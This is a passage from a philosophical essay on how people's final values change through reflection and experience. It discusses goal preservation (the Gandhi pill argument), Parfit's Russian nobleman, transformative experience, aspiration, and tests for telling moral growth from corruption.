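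If she treated the experiences as evidence to average, their order would make no difference. Her starting weight would count as 0.5, the novel as 0 and the hospice as 1, so the average in either order would be (0.5 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.5. Whether reflection converges therefore depends on how people respond to what they learn, which is an empirical question.

There is little evidence on how long order effects last. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a study of how talking to language models affects what people prioritise, cites a review of 25 experiments in which researchers shifted people's reported priorities by small to medium amounts, but adds that a person's underlying ranking usually changes only over years. This suggests that many order effects wear off, like the mood after a film. But an early experience can also determine which experiences a person has later. Carlsmith imagines meeting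 a woman who loves the Stoics and is about to start a medical residency. A man who moves to Delaware with her will read Seneca and make friends he would otherwise never have met. Likewise, someone who reads the egoist novel first may never go to the hospice.

Carlsmith considers how one might show that some procedures for reflecting are better than others. He borrows Enoch's point that we can pick out a good judge of the time because there is a correct time for her to get right. But on the accounts he criticises, there is no correct answer about value until the procedure delivers one, so we can't pick out a good procedure in the same way. Reflective equilibrium has the same difficulty, since someone has to decide how much a simple principle counts against a strong intuition. Scientists may favour simple theories because those have tended to be true, but this gives no reason to favour simple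 values.

A person could reflect on her values using a procedure she already trusts. But she may trust several, and it is unclear why her opinions about procedures should overrule her other values. For example, Fred wants to kill Steve and also wants not to hate anyone. Both are desires, but Yudkowsky lets the second override the first. If she instead uses the procedure that her idealised self would choose, her reasoning is circular, and almost any procedure can pass. Carlsmith writes that "self-ratification is too cheap." A cult convert will say that conversion is how people come to see the truth.

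Carlsmith allows that a person's possible idealised selves may agree about a lot. Hardly any of his own idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, so he can be fairly confident that doing so would be a mistake. Where they disagree, he thinks choosing is partly an act of creation. When a friend worried that his idealised self might be a villain like Voldemort, Carlsmith thought the friend was free to reject that self.

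The friend would reject Voldemort because he cares about people and Voldemort doesn't, so he would be relying on values he already has. Creation in this sense is like Dewey's deliberation, in which a person always takes something for granted while questioning something else. It poses a problem for the layered view only if the friend's present values leave more than one answer open. Carlsmith thinks present values often do. The man in the clothes shop is a small example, because he had never considered how much his future tastes should count.

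### Why Gandhi refuses the pill

Reflection can change people's values without their meaning it to, but that leaves open whether anyone would change a final value on purpose. *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, argues that people normally wouldn't. Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he knows the pill would lead him to murder, and he thinks murder is bad.

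The argument needs several premises, not all of which Arbital spells out:

- Gandhi chooses by comparing the results he expects.
- He judges all of those results by the values he has now, including results that come after his values have changed.
- He understands what the pill would do to him and what he would then do.
- Nothing else about taking the pill is good enough, by his present values, to make up for the murders.

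None of these says that Gandhi's values have a bottom layer. He could hold them in the way the coherence view describes and still refuse to change them, because almost everything he cares about counts against murder. The argument also concerns deliberate change. Arbital distinguishes wanting stable preferences from managing to have them. Allport's sailor never chose to love the sea for its own sake, so he never had a chance to refuse.

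The second premise does most of the work. Let V₀ be the way a person values things now, V_t the way she will value them at time t, and s_t the state of the world at that time. She could aim for the largest total of either

V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + V₀(s₃) + …

or

V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + V₃(s₃) + …

Suppose a composer gets 3 points a year from writing music, which is hard, and a pill would make her love jigsaw puzzles instead. Puzzles are worth 0 to her now, but after the pill they would be worth 10 points a year. Over ten years, the first rule, which uses her current values, gives 30 for refusing the pill and 0 for accepting it. The second, which uses the values she would have at the time, gives 30 for refusing and 100 for accepting. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of goal preservation pointed out that anyone who followed the second rule would want to switch immediately to goals that were very easy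 to achieve. Most people would find that strange, which suggests that they don't follow the second rule, at least for the things they care about most.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that rationality doesn't require anyone to preserve a goal. The argument concerns means-rationality, which is about taking suitable means to one's ends, whatever they are. A person who abandons a goal doesn't violate means-rationality, because by the time she would fail to take the required means to that goal, she no longer has it.

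In one case from the discussion, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight. She paints all day, doesn't press the button, and on the second day leaves the wall half finished. Southan and colleagues would say that she was never irrational, since she was working towards the goal on the first day and didn't have it on the second. A critic answered that she was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted the wall to be blue and keeping the goal was necessary for that. In an exchange about a similar case, Southan suggested that a person could judge the future by her present goal and still regard its failure as irrelevant, since by then she won't have the goal. If so, Marian could disregard the unfinished wall.

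The answer seems to depend on what Marian wants. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit distinguished desires that are conditional on their own persistence from those that aren't. Someone who wants to swim this evening usually wants to only if she will still feel like swimming. If Marian is painting because she fancies a blue wall, she loses nothing when she stops fancying it. If she is painting it for her daughter, who comes home on Friday, then failing to press the button lets her daughter down, and Marian can see this on the first day. Gandhi's opposition to murder isn't conditional on its own persistence, because he wants people to live even if he stops wanting them to.

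So the argument protects some final values much better than others. A woman who loves singing for its own sake may not mind if she loves something else in ten years. The order of reasons doesn't distinguish her love of singing from Gandhi's opposition to murder, because both are final values.

The last premise can fail too. A comment under a post by erratio on LessWrong describes Alex, who has a talent for painting but cares only about how much good music there is, and Beth, who can compose but cares only about paintings. Suppose each could produce ten works a year in the art she is good at and only one in the other. If each works for what she cares about, Alex writes one piece of music and Beth paints one picture. If they exchange values, Alex paints ten pictures and Beth writes ten pieces of music. By her present values, Alex should welcome the exchange because it produces ten times as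 much music, even though she will no longer care about music afterwards. They could also keep their values and agree to make what the other wants, but then each would need to trust the other to make a full effort.

People also try to get rid of some of their own desires. A woman who takes pleasure in a colleague's failures may wish that she didn't, because of her other values. The Gandhi argument gives people a reason to preserve the overall standard by which they judge, but that standard can also give them reasons to change parts of it.

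### The Russian nobleman

Parfit also described a man who acts much as the argument predicts. A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to do so, even if he asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as gone. In middle age he asks her to revoke the document.

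Many people feel that his wife can't treat this request as releasing her from the promise, because she made it to the young man. Parfit used the case to suggest that we may sometimes think of a person's later self almost as someone else. For the goal-preservation argument, the reason the nobleman changed his mind matters more.

Suppose he has grown used to good horses and a house in Petersburg. That is what he feared at twenty-five, and his wife has good reason to refuse. Suppose instead that he has spent fifteen years among peasants and seen that those who receive land without tools or credit lose it to moneylenders within a few seasons. He still wants to help them, but he now knows that the gift would fail. If the young man had known this, he would have wanted her to revoke the document. But he made her promise to refuse whatever he said, so the promise protects his plan to give away the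 land as well as his ideal of helping the peasants.

In a harder case, the older man has come to think that loyalty to the people he knows matters more than equality. He has his tenants, servants and children in mind, and he can explain what his younger self overlooked. The two would disagree about whether he had been corrupted or had grown up, and no further fact about land or moneylenders would settle it. If the layered view is true, his wife can ask which version of him is closer to what he always valued underneath. Otherwise, she needs another way to tell whether he has changed for the better.

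### Choosing what one cannot yet appreciate

Gandhi knew what the pill would do, but in *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that people often lack this knowledge when they make their biggest decisions. Someone who has never had a child can't know what it will be like to have her own, and becoming a parent may also change what she cares about. Paul calls an experience transformative when it both teaches someone what she couldn't have known beforehand and changes what she cares about. Another of her examples is the choice whether to become a vampire. Your friends who have become vampires all say they love it, but the change may have altered what they care about, so you may not be able to rely on their advice.

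Suppose we could give a woman's future satisfaction numbers out of ten:

| | Life without a child | Life with a child |
|---|---|---|
| By her values now | 8 | 5 |
| By the values she would have as a parent | 4 | 9 |

By her present values, she should stay childless. But she will be content later if she stays childless and glad if she has a child, so her later approval can't tell her what to do. Comparing the 9 with the 8 doesn't help, because the rows use different standards and may not share a scale. According to Paul, she also can't fill in the second row beforehand.

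Surveys of parents might help her fill it in. If she cared only about how happy she would be, as someone whose bottom layer was pleasure alone would, they would answer much of her question. But Paul thinks that someone who decided purely by surveys would leave out her own point of view. Paul suggests that the woman ask whether she wants to discover what becoming a parent is like and who she would be. She can answer this without knowing the second row, because it is about a value she has now. However, her decision would then depend heavily on how curious she is, which seems a weak basis for having a child.

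Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about slower changes, in which a person works for years towards a value that she doesn't yet fully grasp. A man might sign up for a course on string quartets because he finds most of them dull but suspects that he is missing something. A wish for an interesting evening doesn't explain why he goes, since he would find the cinema more interesting. Nor does he go for the sake of the music, as a devoted listener would, because he can't hear what such a listener hears.

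Callard calls the reasons of the man at the quartets proleptic, meaning that they anticipate something he doesn't have yet. He acts on his grasp of the value, which he knows is poor. The football fan, by contrast, could have said exactly what she wanted, which was company and fun, and she adopted a new end to get them. The man would be disappointed if the course gave him pleasant evenings but didn't improve his ear.

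On the layered view, he could have a fixed final value, such as appreciating whatever is worth appreciating, and be learning what falls under it. But this value is even vaguer than being a good parent. It doesn't explain why he chose quartets rather than orchids, and he couldn't use it to tell whether he was making progress. The process view fits him better in one respect, because his later understanding will come from the work he puts in. On Callard's account, however, he is trying to get something right. He thinks the quartets are already good and that he needs to improve.

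The music lover's thought that the music has a depth she can't yet appreciate could be false. A recruit to a sect feels the same about its teaching, and keeps attending until she appreciates it. If value exists independently of anybody's attitudes, the music lover is learning to see something real and the recruit may not be. Without that assumption, both succeed by the standards they later hold, and the problem of self-ratification returns.

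### The founders' button

Ngo, who compared old values to old genes, thinks people should welcome new values. In his view, a person's goals have a lot to gain from cooperating, and a good way to do this is to develop compromise goals that each capture the most important parts of several others. He thinks the new goals can satisfy a person's original values while going far beyond them.

A woman might want both to live near the mountains and to practise medicine. She could work at a city hospital and spend her weekends in the mountains, but instead she becomes the doctor in a mountain village. After some years she loves the practice for its own sake, including parts unrelated to either original goal, such as knowing three generations of the same family.

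One reader agreed that people's values often develop like this but denied that this made it desirable. He compared it to a small research charity growing into an enormous company and acquiring new aims, such as profit, good publicity and beating its rivals. One could say that the company's new goals, too, are rich and go far beyond the old ones. But he suggested that if the founders could have pressed a button that prevented the drift at no cost, and ensured that the organisation later spent everything on its original purpose, they should have pressed it.

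This is the Gandhi argument again, with the same strengths. By the founders' present values, a guarantee with no downside that those values will prevail is plainly worth having. Another reader suggested that each new goal can only take resources from existing ones. He was told that new employees aren't purely a loss to the old ones, and that one can't hire people without giving them some influence over the company. He accepted that a new goal might be worth what it took from the others if nothing else would get the work done. The button would remove that loss, so Ngo's best reply is that no such button exists. For example, a village doctor who saw her patients only as a way to live near the mountains would probably be worse at her job, and patients might notice.

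The reply also assumes that the founders know what their purpose is. "Do useful research" leaves most later decisions open, and they would have to work out what it meant as they went, much as the father worked out what it meant to be a good parent. The assumption is even weaker for a child. If a five-year-old girl had pressed a button that made her values permanent, she would have kept her love of her mother, but also her conviction that nothing matters more than sweets and being first. Most adults are glad they had no such button, though this proves little by itself because their gladness comes from values they acquired later. But many five-year-olds also want to be grown up, which gives them a reason of their own not to press it.

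### Telling growth from corruption

If only the process lasts, some feature of it must explain why the village doctor's change looks like growth and the callous landlord's looks like corruption. Approving of the change afterward can't be that feature, because the landlord also approves of who he has become. Requiring approval beforehand is too strict, because a five-year-old girl could then veto most of her education.

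Asking for approval at every step is a natural compromise, but small steps can add up to a disaster. One of Carlsmith's readers proposed something like this for idealisation, with the person endorsing each small change in turn, although he thought the method would stop being useful once it had dealt with the most obvious problems. In 2012 the writer Scott Alexander illustrated the danger by imagining that Gandhi is offered a million dollars to take a pill that reduces his reluctance to murder by 1%. Gandhi could do a lot of good with the money, and 99% of his reluctance is plenty, so he accepts. When he is offered a second pill, he has slightly less reason to refuse. If each pill removes 1% of what remains, he will have about 37% of his original reluctance after a hundred pills (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). He will have approved every step, but the result would have appalled him before he took the first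 pill. Alexander advised choosing a stopping point before the first pill and making it binding, as the nobleman did with his document.

Other tests look at how a change happened. Researchers studying chatbots have recently needed such a test to distinguish people whose values a conversation distorted from people who learned something. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, gives its raters a list of changes that don't count as distortion. One is correcting a factual mistake, after which the person's values adjust naturally. Another is helping people put into words values they already held. A third is genuine moral learning, in which someone thinks about a new view, integrates it, and feels that it authentically represents her values, even though her position has changed.

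The first of these is a change in what Sen called a non-basic judgment, and all three views can approve of it. The second is discovery, as the layered view describes it. The third is harder to apply, because a skilful manipulator would aim to produce a feeling of authenticity, as Carla's hypnotist might have done. Requiring her to think the view through is more useful, because manipulation often works by preventing people from doing so. But that requirement still wouldn't show whether the egoist novel is an education or a trap, since its readers may think about it very carefully.

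Another test Carlsmith considers is whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its content. A speaker who could have talked his audience into anything is a doubtful influence. But children become attached to whichever town they grow up in, and few people think this makes the attachment corrupt. The novel also passes this test, because it persuades people by what it says. None of these tests is decisive alone, but together they help the nobleman's wife ask whether her husband's new beliefs about the peasants are true, whether he would have noticed if they were false, and whether his opinions began to change before or after he bought the horses.

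Suppose a person judges every change in her values by whether it came from truth and careful thought. A defender of the layered view may say that these standards are her bottom layer, because she never revises them and everything else rests on them. The standards may come first when she revises her values, but her other values don't derive from them. Nobody loves singing, or her daughter, for the sake of careful thought, and a person could keep the same standards all her life while her final values changed completely.

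The standards can change as well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dewey replaced the search for an ultimate end with the search for a method of improving value judgments. But he also held that intelligent reflection is a set of habits that people acquire with practice and can improve. Suppose a woman has always made important decisions alone and in a calm mood. Looking back, she notices that she talked herself out of two friendships this way and now misses them, so she starts to talk things over with her sister while she is still angry. She has revised her method because it led her to give up things she valued, some of which she had come to value by using that method. Carlsmith makes the general point that a person may reject a form of reflective equilibrium because it would make her give up something she cherishes.

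Caring about the truth is harder to revise in this way. The woman had a reason to change her method only if she was right about the friendships, and it is hard to think of a criticism of any method that doesn't depend on getting some fact right. That makes concern for the truth a better candidate for a permanent value than calm or solitude. Yet people can lose it too. Carlsmith mentions someone with little interest in the truth who, given the chance, would deliberately lock in comforting falsehoods and prevent further inquiry. If such a man once cared about the truth, his earlier self could call the change corruption, but if he never did, people who call him corrupt are applying their own standard.
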